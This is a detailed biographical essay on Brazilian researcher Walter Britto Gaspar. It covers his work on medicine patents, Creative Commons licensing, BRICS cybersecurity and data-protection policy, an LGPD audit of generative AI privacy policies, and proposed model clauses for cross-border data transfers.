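# Walter Britto Gaspar: career and work on data and AI governance

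## Law, access to medicines and copyright, 2013 to 2018

Walter Britto Gaspar is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher who works on the regulation of personal data and artificial intelligence. At the Center for Technology and Society (CTS) in Rio de Janeiro, he manages CyberBRICS, a project that compares the digital policies of the BRICS countries. He previously worked on medicine patents and copyright licences.

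CTS is part of FGV Direito Rio, the Rio law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private institution of higher education and research founded in 1944. The centre opened in 2003, and its director is Luca Belli, a professor at the school. It studies the legal, social and cultural implications of information and communication technologies, according to FGV's *Center for Technology and Society*. BRICS is an intergovernmental group named after the initials of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and it has admitted more members since 2024.

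### Education

In 2013, while still a law student, Gaspar held a grant from the Fundación Botín, a Spanish foundation with a programme that trains young Latin Americans for public service. He graduated in law from FGV in 2015. In 2017 he received a master's degree in *saúde coletiva* ("collective health") from the Institute of Social Medicine at UERJ, the state university of Rio de Janeiro. This Brazilian discipline combines epidemiology with the social sciences and health policy, and English versions of his biography sometimes translate it as "public health". In 2018 he earned a certificate in graphic design from the Istituto Europeo di Design.

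These dates come from his profile on the CyberBRICS project's site, *Walter B. Gaspar*. OpenForum Europe's biography for a 2023 symposium, *Walter Britto Gaspar*, gives the same dates in nearly the same words, so both probably come from one text and the second does little to confirm the first.

*Walter Britto Gaspar*, a fuller entry in the Brazilian research directory BrCris, also lists specialist courses in privacy and data protection at Data Privacy Brasil, a teaching and research organisation, and at CIDE, a public research centre in Mexico, as well as a copyright course at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The entry doesn't date these courses, so it is unclear whether he trained in data protection before or after he began to work on it. It places his doctoral studies in a programme on public policy, strategies and development at the Institute of Economics of UFRJ, the federal university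 in Rio.

### Patents and the price of medicines

Gaspar's biographies describe his master's research only as a study of the intersection of innovation policy, industrial property and access to medicines in Brazil, without giving its method or findings. The relationship between patents and access to medicines is well documented.

A patent entitles its holder to stop others from making, selling or importing an invention in the country that grants it, normally for twenty years from the application. A patent on a medicine keeps out generic manufacturers, who would copy the molecule and sell it for slightly more than it costs to make. Suppose a drug costs $50 per patient per year to produce, 10,000 patients could pay $80 for it, and 1,000 of them could pay $1,000. A sole seller who must set one price would make $950,000 above production costs by charging $1,000, but only $300,000 by charging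 $80, so it would choose the higher price and 9,000 people would go without. Competition between generic producers would push the price towards $50, which all of them could pay.

Where the state buys the medicine, as Brazil does for HIV, the harm shifts to the public budget. A health service that must treat everyone cannot break off negotiations, and in the invented case it would pay $10 million for 10,000 patients instead of $800,000 or less. Relying on one lawful source also puts supply at risk, because if that company's production fails, or it decides not to register the drug in a country, there is nobody else to buy from.

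Clinical trials are expensive and copying a finished molecule is cheap, so a company that expected generic rivals from the first day would have little reason to pay for trials of a new drug. This is a serious argument for patents, but it is less helpful in deciding how long exclusivity should last, or whether a poorer country should pay as much towards research as a rich one.

Brazil granted no patents on medicines until a 1996 law changed the rule, so its laboratories could make seven antiretrovirals (the drugs that hold HIV in check) as generics. This lowered the cost of treatment and widened access. Newer antiretrovirals were patented, and the government's main tool for lowering their prices was the compulsory licence, by which a state allows someone other than the patent holder to make or import a product, usually for a royalty. In August 2001 the health minister, José Serra, announced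 such a licence for Roche's nelfinavir, and Roche lowered the drug's price before the licence took effect. In 2007 the government issued one for Merck's efavirenz and imported generics from India until a public laboratory in Rio could produce the drug.

*Licenciamento compulsório no Brasil* (2013), Marco Tulio de Barros e Castro's thesis from the UFRJ doctoral programme that Gaspar later joined, examines the institutions and policies behind compulsory licensing. A compulsory licence can lower the price of an existing drug but does not by itself fund the development of new ones. Campaigners in those years wanted a reform that would support both access and innovation. *Porque o Brasil deveria reformar sua lei de patentes* (2015), by the Access Campaign of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, presented patent reform as a way to do this.

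### Universities Allied for Essential Medicines

From 2013 to 2016 Gaspar was national coordinator of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), an international student organisation with a Brazilian branch. UAEM acts earlier than a compulsory licence does, when a university decides what to do with its own patent. It wants universities to change how they patent and license so that medicines reach low- and middle-income countries, and to direct their medical research to the needs of people worldwide. It also trains students to press for both changes. According to its description of itself in Idealist's *Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM)*, it focuses on universities because their scientists contribute a good deal to developing new drugs, and because universities profess a commitment to the public good that their members can hold them to.

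A university that discovers a promising compound seldom pays for the large trials itself. It patents the compound and licenses it to a company. If the licence is exclusive, worldwide and unconditional, the company controls the price everywhere. The university could instead keep the right to let generic producers supply poorer countries, while the company stays the only seller in the rich markets where it expects to recover its costs. The university has most of its bargaining power before it signs, because later changes need the company's agreement.

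A slide presentation by Luciana de Melo Nunes Lopes, of UAEM Brasil, describes a campaign over the price of stavudine, an HIV drug that Yale had licensed exclusively to Bristol-Myers Squibb. The company took the drug through clinical development, and by 1998 it was the most prescribed antiretroviral in the world. In 2001 Yale students and Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned over its price in South Africa. Yale had to ask the company to reopen the terms of the licence, and the price fell by 96%. The students' campaign was probably not the only cause. In the same months, Indian generic firms were undercutting the established prices of AIDS drugs, and the pharmaceutical industry was losing a very public court fight with the South African government. Still, the case shows that a university can get a licence's terms reopened after signing it, at least when the company is already under pressure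 from others.

The branch belonged to GTPI, a Brazilian civil-society working group on intellectual property, according to a 2016 submission by Vieira, Scopel and colleagues to a United Nations panel on access to medicines. The other members included AIDS support groups from several states, the national federation of pharmacists, the consumer institute Idec and the human rights organisation Conectas. Membership involved the student group in questions of national patent law, well beyond the licensing policy of any one campus. Gaspar's biographies give his post and its dates but do not name a campaign that he ran, so none of the coalition's work can safely be credited to him personally.

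He was still working on the subject in 2017, when he held a research grant for a project on industrial property and access to medicines. The project was a collaboration between Fiocruz, the federal public health foundation in Rio, and the Shuttleworth Foundation, a South African funder of open knowledge and open technology. Fiocruz has a practical as well as a scholarly stake in patent law, since its own laboratory, Farmanguinhos, began producing efavirenz after the compulsory licence. The biographies give the project's topic but no results.

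### Copyright and Creative Commons

Gaspar's thinking on copyright is much better documented, because he co-wrote a book about it. Branco and Britto (2013) called *O que é Creative Commons?* the first guide in Portuguese to Creative Commons licences, the standard texts authors use to tell the public in advance what it may do with their work. Sérgio Branco was a professor at FGV and a specialist in copyright. Gaspar, who signed as Walter Britto, was two years away from completing his degree. The English edition, *What is Creative Commons?* (Branco and Britto, 2017), introduces him as "an academic in Law" who had worked on FGV's Creative Commons project. The phrase most likely translates *acadêmico de Direito*, which in Brazil means a law student.

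CTS ran that project, so he seems to have been connected with the centre since his student years. Ronaldo Lemos, the founder of CTS, tells the project's history in the preface. Lemos had worked at Harvard's Berkman Center (now the Berkman Klein Center) in 2001 and 2002, and in March 2003 he brought Lawrence Lessig, a founder of Creative Commons, to a seminar in Brazil. The musician Gilberto Gil, who had just become minister of culture, backed the idea. Lawyers and volunteers spent about a year adapting the licences to Brazilian law, and the licences were launched in Porto Alegre in June 2004. Brazil was the third country to join, after Japan and Finland.

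The book's argument begins with the Brazilian copyright act, Law 9,610 of 1998, which requires the author's "prior and express" authorisation for any use of a work and lists copying as its first example. Permission cannot be implied, so a musician who puts a song on a personal website for fans to download has not legally allowed them to copy it, even if the intention looks obvious. Branco and Britto add that the act's limits are unclear even to specialists, and that other countries set different ones. Treaties set some minimums, such as protection of musical works for the author's life plus fifty years, and let each state decide on private copying, remixing or educational use.

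An author could solve this by writing their own licence. Branco and Britto accept that the law permits this, but ask who would draft the licence, whether anyone would understand it, and how its terms would fit with those of other authors' licences. They see the advantage of Creative Commons as its standard wording, not any new legal power. Users can recognise the wording at once, and it grants essentially the same rights everywhere.

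The licence comes in six versions, all of which require credit to the author. The author chooses whether others may use the work commercially, and whether they may adapt it freely, adapt it only if they release the result under the same licence, or not adapt it at all. The licences cover only economic rights. They do not affect what Brazilian law calls moral rights, which an author cannot sign away and which chiefly include the right to claim authorship.

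The opening chapter centres on two cases from 2011. In June, the city of São Paulo's education department licensed its teaching materials so that anyone could copy and adapt them for non-commercial use, provided they shared any adaptations under the same terms. The education secretary explained that other cities had been asking to use the materials. Branco and Britto defend the decision, arguing that taxpayers had already paid for the materials and that the constitution obliges every level of government to provide access to culture, education and science. The second case is *Runa Kuti*, a documentary about people of indigenous descent in Buenos Aires. Its directors, Paola Castaño and Dailos Batista, had no such duty, but they wanted viewers and had found a little over 1,200 in a month on the video site Vimeo. They chose a stricter licence, which lets people share the film but not sell or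 alter it.

Branco and Britto relate both cases to scarcity. They argue that, for three centuries, copyright was based on the assumption that industry controlled the number of copies. Digital copying ended that control, and the technical locks companies used to try to restore it were expensive and ineffective. They accept that Warner does not want the Harry Potter films given away, but argue that a rule designed for Warner also binds a school department and two documentary makers who want their work shared freely.

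This argument about the cost of getting permission holds up well. The promise of certainty for users is weaker, because people can only license rights they hold. Someone who uploads a song containing another musician's recording cannot license that recording. A voluntary scheme also opens only the works whose owners want them open, which is presumably why the book ends with reform of the copyright act. The book's own notices seem to conflict. The copyright page reserves all rights and warns that unauthorised reproduction breaks Law 9,610, while a Creative Commons notice on the next page allows readers to copy and remix the book for non-commercial purposes. A lawyer can reconcile the two, since the Creative Commons notice is itself an authorisation, but the licences were meant to spare people this kind of puzzle.

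The book's introduction describes how works cross borders easily while the rules on them differ from country to country. Gaspar later took up a similar problem with personal data, where ready-made contract terms are also among the remedies. However, an author who adopts a Creative Commons licence gives away their own rights, whereas companies that sign a data transfer clause are dealing in information about other people.

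## Research and coordination at the Center for Technology and Society

Gaspar worked on Creative Commons at CTS as a student and later became a researcher there on CyberBRICS. His biographies don't give a start date for the research role, but he was probably on the project by 2020. In a footnote to the opening chapter of the project's cybersecurity book, *CyberBRICS*, project director Luca Belli (2021) thanks "Mr. Walter Britto" for his feedback and editorial work. FGV launched the book on 26 February 2021 at a webinar, *Cybersecurity and digital sovereignty in the BRICS countries* (2021).

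Judging by his posts on the project's site, the date was early that year or in 2019. CyberBRICS appears to list posts newest first, and his two essays on data protection come below a post about a survey that found new digital tracking measures in 20 countries after the Covid-19 pandemic began. The essays discuss MyData, a movement that wants intermediaries to handle personal data as the person concerned has consented. Gaspar also returned to his old subject in an article with Alan Rossi Silva and Pedro Villardi on patent terms and the pandemic. With Yasmin Curzi, another CTS researcher, he criticised Brazil's AI strategy as too vague.

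### How CyberBRICS compares countries

Belli justifies the choice of countries partly by their size. When he wrote, the five original BRICS states had about 3.2 billion people, over 40% of the world's population. Their rules also affect foreigners who buy their technology or trade with them. FGV Direito Rio adds that the next billion internet users will probably come from these countries.

The governments also agreed at their 2017 summit to promote data protection together, and Belli notes that all five then adopted or updated their rules on it. The agreement may not have been the main cause. The European Union's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, and according to Belli, its article on data breaches directly inspired the Brazilian drafters. The European article requires companies to notify the authority within 72 hours where feasible, whereas the Brazilian law sets the deadline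 as a "reasonable time" and leaves the regulator to define it.

CTS runs the project with universities in Moscow, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Cape Town and with the Centre for Internet and Society in New Delhi. Researchers answer the same policy questions for each country in parallel reports, so readers can compare, for example, the Russian and Indian sections on cybercrime. Belli reported that only South Africa, of the five countries, had signed the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime. Russia had not signed even though it belonged to the Council of Europe, which drew up the treaty.

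According to FGV Direito Rio, the project aims to map existing rules, identify the best practices and suggest policies. Parallel reports serve the first aim well. The second is harder because judging whether a rule is good practice requires knowing how the authorities apply it and what happened afterwards, which the text of a law doesn't show.

The 2021 book left out telecommunications regulation and training. The project planned to study these next, along with internet access and digital public services. A later volume, *SmartBRICS*, produced with a unit of the United Nations University, covers the digital transformation of the five countries. CyberBRICS also lists two collections that Belli and Gaspar co-edited, one on personal data in the BRICS and the other on AI from the perspective of the global majority.

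### Proposals for Brazilian cybersecurity

Gaspar's own part in the cybersecurity work is easier to establish from 2023, when he was the last of eight named authors on *Cibersegurança*, a study of Brazilian law. In it, Belli, Franqueira and colleagues (2023) proposed a national legal framework. They argued that most approaches protect computers and data but overlook the people who depend on them, and they divided the field into the security of data, critical infrastructure, democratic processes and individuals.

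They then reviewed the federal rules and found gaps, poor coordination between sectors and a habit of treating cybersecurity as a military matter. The government had adopted an information security policy in 2018 but never fully implemented it. A strategy issued in 2020 filled in only one part of that policy and was due to lapse in 2023.

Their draft law centres on a National Cybersecurity Agency with its own budget and enough independence to act. A committee would give other interested sectors a voice in the agency's work, and a national network would connect the agency with research centres. The draft also provides for security certification, incident response and training for adults who left school before digital risks were taught. Belli and colleagues also suggest studying tax incentives for organisations that invest in security, so that the law would not rely on punishment alone.

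The case for a single agency is that an attack on a bank or a power company can spread across several regulators' jurisdictions within hours. However, those regulators know their own industries, and a new agency would have to earn their cooperation. The proposed committee would help only if it had real influence over the agency's decisions.

Gaspar also co-wrote a longer book on the subject, *Governança e regulação da cibersegurança no Brasil* (Belli, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the puzzle that Brazil does well in international cybersecurity rankings, yet attacks keep paralysing its courts and banks. Both can be true if the rankings mostly measure whether a country has laws and institutions. The book covers the technical and educational sides of cybersecurity as well as its regulation, and relates them to the national strategy the government issued in August 2025.

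Its preface is by Marcos Antonio Amaro dos Santos, the army general who headed the presidency's Institutional Security Office. This is a little surprising because the 2023 study criticized military control, but it suggests that the group had the government's attention. It is unclear whether the new strategy was influenced by the 2023 proposal.

### Generative AI and the data protection law

Gaspar also coordinates Data Regulations, the CTS project on personal data. Its research group, which FGV calls Data and AI Regulations, meets weekly to discuss readings. In Brazil, it studies how digital platforms and generative AI services comply with the LGPD, the general data protection law of 2018. It also follows international data transfers and compares data and AI rules in Latin America and the BRICS. The group hopes that companies and the national data protection authority (ANPD) will use its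 results.

One product of this work is a short paper on seven AI services, by Belli, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *IA Generativa e LGPD*. Gaspar is the third of its eight authors. The cover design is credited to "W. Britto", who is probably Gaspar, as he has a certificate in graphic design.

The researchers picked the consumer services with the most app downloads in the first ten days after launch, and added Meta AI because of its position in Brazil. Most Brazilians (78%) access the internet mainly through prepaid mobile plans, which typically sponsor the use of Meta's apps.

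Five researchers separately read each service's privacy policy and related documents and answered 14 yes-or-no questions. The paper doesn't identify which of its eight authors they were. They took the questions from the LGPD or ANPD regulations and kept to duties whose meaning they considered settled. For instance, the law requires a company to publish the identity of its data protection officer, who handles questions about personal data, and a 2024 ANPD resolution specifies that this means a full name.

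| Service | Criteria met (of 14) | Policy in Portuguese | Identifies the data protection officer | Gives the legal mechanism for transfers abroad | Names destination countries | Lists all the user's rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Claude | 11 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta AI | 11 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT | 9 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
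| Copilot | 8 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Grok | 6 | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 5 | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The only criteria that all seven services met were having a privacy policy, identifying the company responsible for the data and listing the types of data handled. Six policies mentioned security measures, but only those of Copilot and Gemini gave any detail. Five disclosed the use of scraped or publicly available data, and three of these gave a legal basis for it.

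Belli and colleagues argue that companies can't blame unclear regulation for failing to meet duties as cheap and simple as these. They see signs that companies comply only for appearance and suggest that the ANPD may need to act more forcefully. Their criticism is hard to dispute in the case of the data protection officer, since a company could correct the omission with one line of text.

The totals deserve less weight. Three of the 14 questions concern transfers abroad, so a policy that doesn't mention them loses three points. Grok lost all three because its clause on transfers was in an addendum for people in the European Union, which the researchers decided didn't count for Brazilians. That decision was sensible, but it was still a judgement. A privacy policy also shows only what a company discloses, so a service with 11 points could still misuse the data.

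CTS later tried to automate this kind of reading, because policies change faster than people can check them. According to *Avaliação Automatizada de Políticas de Privacidade de Empresas de IA* (2026), Microsoft had changed the policy covering Copilot fifteen times since it first mentioned the service there. The paper describes a browser tool that finds a site's privacy policy and uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether it meets each of 23 criteria fully, partly or not at all. The paper lists no author, so it can't count as Gaspar's work.

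The test covered the same seven services. The tool graded each policy five times, and the test compared its most frequent answers with the grades of CTS researchers. Agreement ranged from 0.508 to 0.733 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The tool was most consistent on Grok's policy, scoring 0.803 across its five runs, but its agreement with the researchers on that policy was only 0.508, tied for the lowest. Repeating the test therefore does not reveal mistakes that the tool makes consistently.

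The tool's answers always matched the researchers' on whether a policy was available in Portuguese. Their answers on the identity of the data protection officer differed for all seven services, although the 2025 paper had treated identifying the officer as one of the plainest duties in the law. In ChatGPT's case, the tool seems to have relied on a contact address and missed the officer's name further down. The paper recommends using the tool to assist human reviewers, which seems right given these results.

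### Working with Luca Belli

The CyberBRICS team page lists Belli as director and Gaspar as manager. The page is undated, but the 2025 cybersecurity book similarly describes Gaspar as a researcher and project coordinator for both CyberBRICS and Data Regulations. The 2023 study also lists Belli as director and Gaspar as executive director of CPDP LatAm, the Latin American conference on computers, privacy and data protection.

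Belli is listed first on the studies and books he and Gaspar have written or edited together, and the descriptions of these works don't list who wrote which part. Not every argument in them can be assumed to be Gaspar's own, though he put his name to all of them. The early posts are a better guide to his individual interests.

Both men also advise public bodies. Belli joined the presidency's National Cybersecurity Committee in 2024 and its council on digital transformation in 2025. Gaspar is a substitute member of the city of Rio's council on data protection and privacy.

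This body, which the city council created through a 2021 law, first met in December 2023. Prefeitura do Rio's *Reunião de Instalação do Conselho Municipal de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2023) sets out the body's powers, which are purely advisory. It helps the city administration apply the LGPD, proposes guidelines and reports twice a year on how the city carries out its data protection policy. Substitutes may speak and join working groups, but only full members may vote.

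Gaspar is not on the attendance list for that first meeting, but he was representing FGV by 5 November 2024, according to Prefeitura do Rio. The mayor appointed him to the unpaid post for the 2025–2027 term in *Decreto Rio "P" Nº 626* (2025). Erica Bakonyi, a CTS colleague who worked on both cybersecurity studies, holds FGV's full seat.

In June 2025 Prefeitura do Rio listed Gaspar, a lawyer with a master's degree in collective health, in a working group on data protection training and awareness in the municipal health network. The council unanimously approved the group's final report and six other reports on 8 December 2025, and Prefeitura do Rio records that he attended.

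### Conferences, teaching and the doctorate

Besides his work for CPDP LatAm, Gaspar sat on the programme committee of the OpenForum Academy Symposium, and OpenForum Europe listed him as a speaker at the symposium's 2023 edition. He also spoke at an FGV conference, *Cybersecurity and Digital Sovereignty*, on a panel that discussed how the international agenda on cybercrime shapes national priorities. The panel included speakers from Brazil's telecommunications regulator and Moscow's Higher School of Economics.

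According to the 2025 cybersecurity book, he teaches *Ética na Manipulação de Dados* ("ethics in data handling") at FGV's School of Applied Mathematics, where his students are more likely to build data systems than to regulate them.

Gaspar's doctoral program is almost certainly at UFRJ, where BrCris, FGV, CyberBRICS and the biographies in the 2023 and 2025 cybersecurity studies all place it. The Portobello Bookshop places it at UERJ in an author note, but may have confused it with his master's degree, which he took there. His doctoral research concerns Brazil's innovation system for quantum technologies. He was still a doctoral student when the 2025 book appeared, and there is no record that he has since completed the degree.

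## Data sovereignty and transfers between BRICS countries

Gaspar has co-written two long texts on how personal data should move between the BRICS countries. The first, a 2024 article in *Computer Law & Security Review*, explains why governments want control over data. He wrote it with Luca Belli and Shilpa Singh Jaswant, an assistant professor at Jindal Global Law School in India. The second proposes contract terms under which data could still cross borders. It is the concluding chapter of *Personal Data Architectures in the BRICS Countries*, a book that he and Belli edited for Oxford University Press in 2025.

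### The meaning of data sovereignty

Belli, Gaspar and Singh Jaswant (2024), in *Data Sovereignty and Data Transfers as Fundamental Elements of Digital Transformation*, define data sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand who processes data, how and why, to process data itself, and to regulate the processing effectively. The definition builds partly on Belli's earlier definition of AI sovereignty. It doesn't include location, so a country could keep every server on its own soil and still lack data sovereignty if it didn't have enough engineers or a competent regulator.

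The article applies the idea at three levels. A state has data sovereignty if it can control the data generated within its borders and use them in the national interest. A company has it if it can protect and exploit the data its business produces. For individuals, it means control over information about themselves. Germany's Constitutional Court called this "informational self-determination" in a 1983 ruling on the census. Brazil's LGPD lists this right among its foundations.

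These levels can conflict, because a state that reads its citizens' messages gains control over data at their expense. Belli and colleagues argue that legitimate sovereignty means steering data towards national development and giving people control over their own data, and that it excludes unchecked government access. That limit is sensible, but it isn't part of the definition, which a surveillance state could meet by understanding, processing and regulating data well.

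The article also objects to sorting states into defenders of a free internet and authoritarian champions of "cyber sovereignty", usually China and Russia. It accepts that some BRICS governments have authoritarian tendencies and poor human rights records. But Western governments restrict technology and data too. France blocked TikTok in New Caledonia in 2024, the United States limits sales of advanced chips to China, and the European Commission has made digital sovereignty a priority. In the Schrems cases, concerns about American surveillance led the European Union's highest court to strike down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

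These examples show that democracies also control data flows, but they don't show that all controls are alike. The Schrems cases began when an Austrian campaigner complained about Facebook, and he won because the court was independent of the governments and companies involved. Someone in a country without such courts could hardly have done the same. The old division is crude, but it captures this difference, which matters to the people whose data are at stake.

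The article's economic argument is that most developing countries depend on a few large companies for their digital technology. These companies' design choices determine what data a service collects and where the data go, and a government that relies on the service has to make policy around those choices. Brazilian scholars have complained since the 1980s that companies extract information in Brazil and process it at headquarters abroad, where the processing creates jobs and taxable income.

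Belli and colleagues offer China as proof that a poorer country can escape this dependence through investment, regulation and support for domestic firms. They say that China was classed as a least developed country until the early 2000s, but the United Nations never put it on that list. A bigger problem is that few countries have a home market as large as China's. They also note that Russia has struggled to copy China's closed internet because Russians already relied on the open one. Their case that dependence is harmful is stronger than their case that other countries can escape it as China did.

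### The dispute over data localisation

Data localisation is a legal duty to store certain data inside the country. Russia has required it for its citizens' personal data since 2015 and can block sites that don't comply. India allows transfers by default but requires payment companies and insurers to keep their records in India. Brazil and South Africa have no general localisation rule for personal data.

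The 2025 chapter describes China's duty to store data locally as covering all personal data unless the regulator decides otherwise. The 2024 article describes it the same way, but also cites the narrower rule in Article 40 of China's personal information law, which covers critical infrastructure and companies handling more than a set quantity of data. Article 40 is the better guide for an ordinary business.

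Critics of localisation have a strong case, and Belli and colleagues report much of it. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argues that storing data at home doesn't stop foreign spies, who can break into networks remotely, and that keeping data in one place can make attacks easier. Localisation also costs money. A small firm may lose access to the most convenient cloud provider, and a multinational may need separate systems even for routine data such as staff records.

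GSMA, the mobile operators' association, estimated that open data flows in connected devices could bring gains of up to 0.5% of GDP in Brazil and 2.6% in South Africa, and raise employment by up to 0.2% and 1.3% respectively. These are upper limits from an industry body with an interest in the result, so they are best read as optimistic.

In reply, the article defends localisation only for some kinds of data. Information about how critical infrastructure works, for instance, could help an attacker, and keeping it within the country's jurisdiction lets the state enforce security rules. The article acknowledges that local storage alone doesn't create an industry and that localisation can make domestic surveillance easier. It also predicts that restrictions will reduce economic gains unless they are part of a well-funded development strategy.

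These concessions leave little support for a blanket rule such as Russia's. China's success doesn't support one either, because the Cybersecurity Law that set its main storage rules took effect in 2017, when its largest internet companies were already well established.

### What the national laws share

The Oxford book addresses the practical problem of moving data between countries with different laws. In the introduction, *Understanding the BRICS Countries, Their Digital Cooperation*, Belli (2025) says that the book describes these legal systems and does not set out to judge how governments misuse data. The chapters on the five original BRICS members each open with the country's constitutional and human rights background.

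In the concluding chapter, *Building Bridges to Foster Sustainable Data Flows amongst the BRICS Countries*, Gaspar and Belli (2025) find what they call a shared skeleton in the data protection laws of the five original members. All five laws define personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person. They require a lawful basis and a specific purpose for using data, and they require companies to collect no more than they need. People can see and correct their data, withdraw consent, and have a company delete data it processed with their consent.

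The five laws differ in whom they cover. South Africa protects data about companies as well as people. India treats everyone under 18 as too young to consent, while China requires parental consent for children under 14 and Brazil sets the age at 12. South Africa's law is also the only one that doesn't apply to foreign companies serving the country from abroad.

Enforcement differs more. Of the 11 members in Belli's table, only South Africa has a fully independent data protection authority. He calls Brazil's and India's authorities formally independent, although India had not yet set up its board when he wrote and Brazil's justice ministry controlled its authority's budget. He classes the other eight as not independent. The concluding chapter, however, describes the Egyptian and Emirati regulators as independent, which contradicts the table on a point that matters for trust between countries.

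The rules on transfers also vary. The LGPD allows data to leave Brazil if the ANPD has found the destination's protection adequate, if the sender offers guarantees such as standard contract clauses, or if the person specifically consents. Other grounds include saving a life, performing a contract and carrying out public policy. Gaspar and Belli find one ground puzzling because it covers a transfer that "results in" a commitment under an international agreement, when one would expect the transfer to result from the commitment. They leave it to the ANPD to say what the legislators meant.

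### Four routes to legal interoperability

Legal interoperability means that national rules are compatible enough for data to move lawfully, even though the laws are not identical. Gaspar and Belli compare four ways of achieving it and note that countries could combine them.

A treaty could set common standards and oblige regulators to cooperate. It would give the most certainty, but governments would have to negotiate and ratify it, which the chapter describes as highly unlikely for now.

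Under mutual adequacy decisions, each country would officially recognize that the others protect data well enough, so companies could send data between them without special paperwork. But if each of the 11 members assessed the other ten, they would need 110 decisions and would have to keep each one current as laws changed. A willing government can move faster. Russia automatically accepts every party to the Council of Europe's data protection convention and has separately approved countries including Angola, Gabon and South Africa. It is hard to tell from such quick approvals how carefully anyone examined the other country's law.

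Model contractual clauses are terms that regulators approve once and companies then put in their contracts, binding the sender and receiver of data to agreed protections. Binding corporate rules provide similar protections for transfers within a multinational group. Countries could recognise each other's approvals of these rules, but the rules are of little use to a small exporter with an unrelated customer abroad.

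Gaspar and Belli prefer the two contractual tools, especially model clauses, because they are quicker to adopt and easier to update. The 2024 article had reached the same conclusion, and Gaspar's early book on Creative Commons made a similar case for standard wording. Contracts also have a diplomatic advantage, because Brazil's regulator could approve a set of clauses without publicly declaring whether Chinese law protects people adequately.

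The chapter calls the clauses a practical option for every member, which is too hopeful. Russia doesn't recognise model clauses as a basis for transfers. The chapter suggests including them in a contract that the customer accepts, since Russia allows transfers needed to perform a contract. Egypt requires a licence. The chapter also reports that the United Arab Emirates has no mechanism for using contracts to protect data sent to countries it hasn't approved, though another passage suggests that signed agreements can be enough.

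### The proposed principles and clauses

The chapter first proposes that the BRICS countries agree on 17 principles. Eleven are normative, such as informed consent, transparency, accuracy, security and a ban on discriminatory processing, and most of these are familiar from existing laws. The other six are operational principles about how a system should work, including effective oversight, privacy by design and "facilitative regulation", which means grants and tax breaks for companies that develop better ways to protect data. The last idea comes largely from China, where officials use incentives as well as prohibitions.

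The tension in the 2024 article recurs in the proposal's first principle, informational self-determination. It gives individuals a right to control their data and states a right to regulate and promote the use of data in the national interest. The chapter doesn't specify which right prevails when they conflict.

The annexed clauses are more precise. They govern a contract between an exporter and an importer in two BRICS countries, and their main terms are these:

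- The importer may use the data only for the agreed purpose, apart from narrow exceptions such as protecting someone's vital interests, and must delete or anonymise them when they are no longer needed.
- It must report a data breach to the exporter within 72 hours where feasible.
- It may pass data to a third party only on listed conditions, such as an equally protective contract or the person's explicit consent.
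- It must answer people's requests within a month, which it can extend by two more, and must let them challenge significant automated decisions and obtain a human review.
- People can enforce the clauses although they never signed them, and can sue in the country where they live. If both companies caused the harm, each is liable for all of it.

The law of the exporter's country governs the contract, and the importer must submit to that country's regulator. The companies can add protections but can't weaken the text.

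The authors believe that companies could readily use the clauses, but the draft posted by CyberBRICS needs corrections first. Its title refers to transfers to processors, which handle data on another company's instructions, but the text defines the importer as a controller, the company that makes the decisions. Two later clauses refer to paragraphs 22.5 and 22.6, which don't exist. One of the missing paragraphs was apparently meant to contain the importer's duty to warn the exporter when it can't comply, although clause 24 includes a similar duty.

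### A transfer from China to Brazil

Suppose an online retailer in Shanghai wants to send the names and purchase histories of 200,000 customers to a company in Brazil that will analyse their buying habits. Chinese law lists six situations in which a company doesn't need consent, such as when it needs the data to perform a contract. Analysing buying habits is unlikely to qualify, so the retailer needs each customer's informed, voluntary and explicit consent.

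Even with consent, Gaspar and Belli explain, the transfer must go through one of three official channels: a government security assessment, a certification or China's standard contract. China relaxed this requirement in March 2024 for many smaller transfers, but a transfer covering 200,000 customers is too large for the general exemption, which applies to fewer than 100,000 people a year. If the data aren't sensitive, the retailer can choose between certification and the standard contract.

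Shared BRICS clauses would help if China's regulator accepted them in place of its own contract. The retailer could then use the same clauses for Brazil, India and South Africa, if those countries also accepted them. A customer in Shanghai could ask the Brazilian company to correct a record and could sue in China if it refused.

The clauses would not remove the need for consent, override a duty to store data in China, or replace the security assessment if the retailer were sending data on a million people. Without official recognition, they would only add paperwork, since the retailer would still have to sign the Chinese contract. By its own terms, each text also prevails over conflicting agreements.

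The Brazilian company would also have to accept the decisions of the Cyberspace Administration of China, a regulator that the authors themselves say is not independent.

### Government access to the data

The proposal is weakest when a government wants the data, because a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and neither company can promise how the police or an intelligence agency will behave.

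Gaspar and Belli document weak limits on government access to data in four BRICS countries. Chinese security laws rely on broad terms such as "public security" and "societal interests", with little independent oversight. Russia's Federal Security Service can obtain stored data without telling the person concerned. India's government can exempt its agencies from the data protection law on grounds such as sovereignty and public order. South Africa's Constitutional Court found the country's interception law unconstitutional, and legal experts have criticised the attempt to fix it.

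Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, exempts public security, defence and criminal investigation, and Congress has not passed the separate law that should cover them. Older statutes still provide safeguards where they apply, such as requiring a judge's authorisation.

To limit the damage, the clauses require an importer that receives a government demand to tell the exporter about it, if local law allows, check whether the demand is lawful, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds, and hand over no more than necessary. These duties have some value where courts will hear a challenge, but very little where the law requires secrecy and no independent judge is available.

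Before any data move, both companies must also declare that they have no reason to believe the destination's laws would prevent the importer from keeping its promises. The clauses allow government access only if it respects fundamental rights and is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. A Brazilian exporter that had read the chapter's account of Chinese law would find it hard to sign that declaration for a transfer to China. If it took the clause seriously, many of the transfers that the authors want to encourage couldn't go ahead, but if it signed as a formality, its customers would be relying on protections that neither company could guarantee.

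The European Union's court faced the same difficulty in its 2020 Schrems judgment. It allowed exporters to keep using standard contractual clauses but required them to check whether the destination's law let the importer comply. Companies, rather than regulators, must therefore make a hard judgement about foreign surveillance, although they usually know less and want the deal to proceed. Encryption can protect data better than a contractual promise if the exporter keeps the key, but it doesn't help when the importer needs to read the data.

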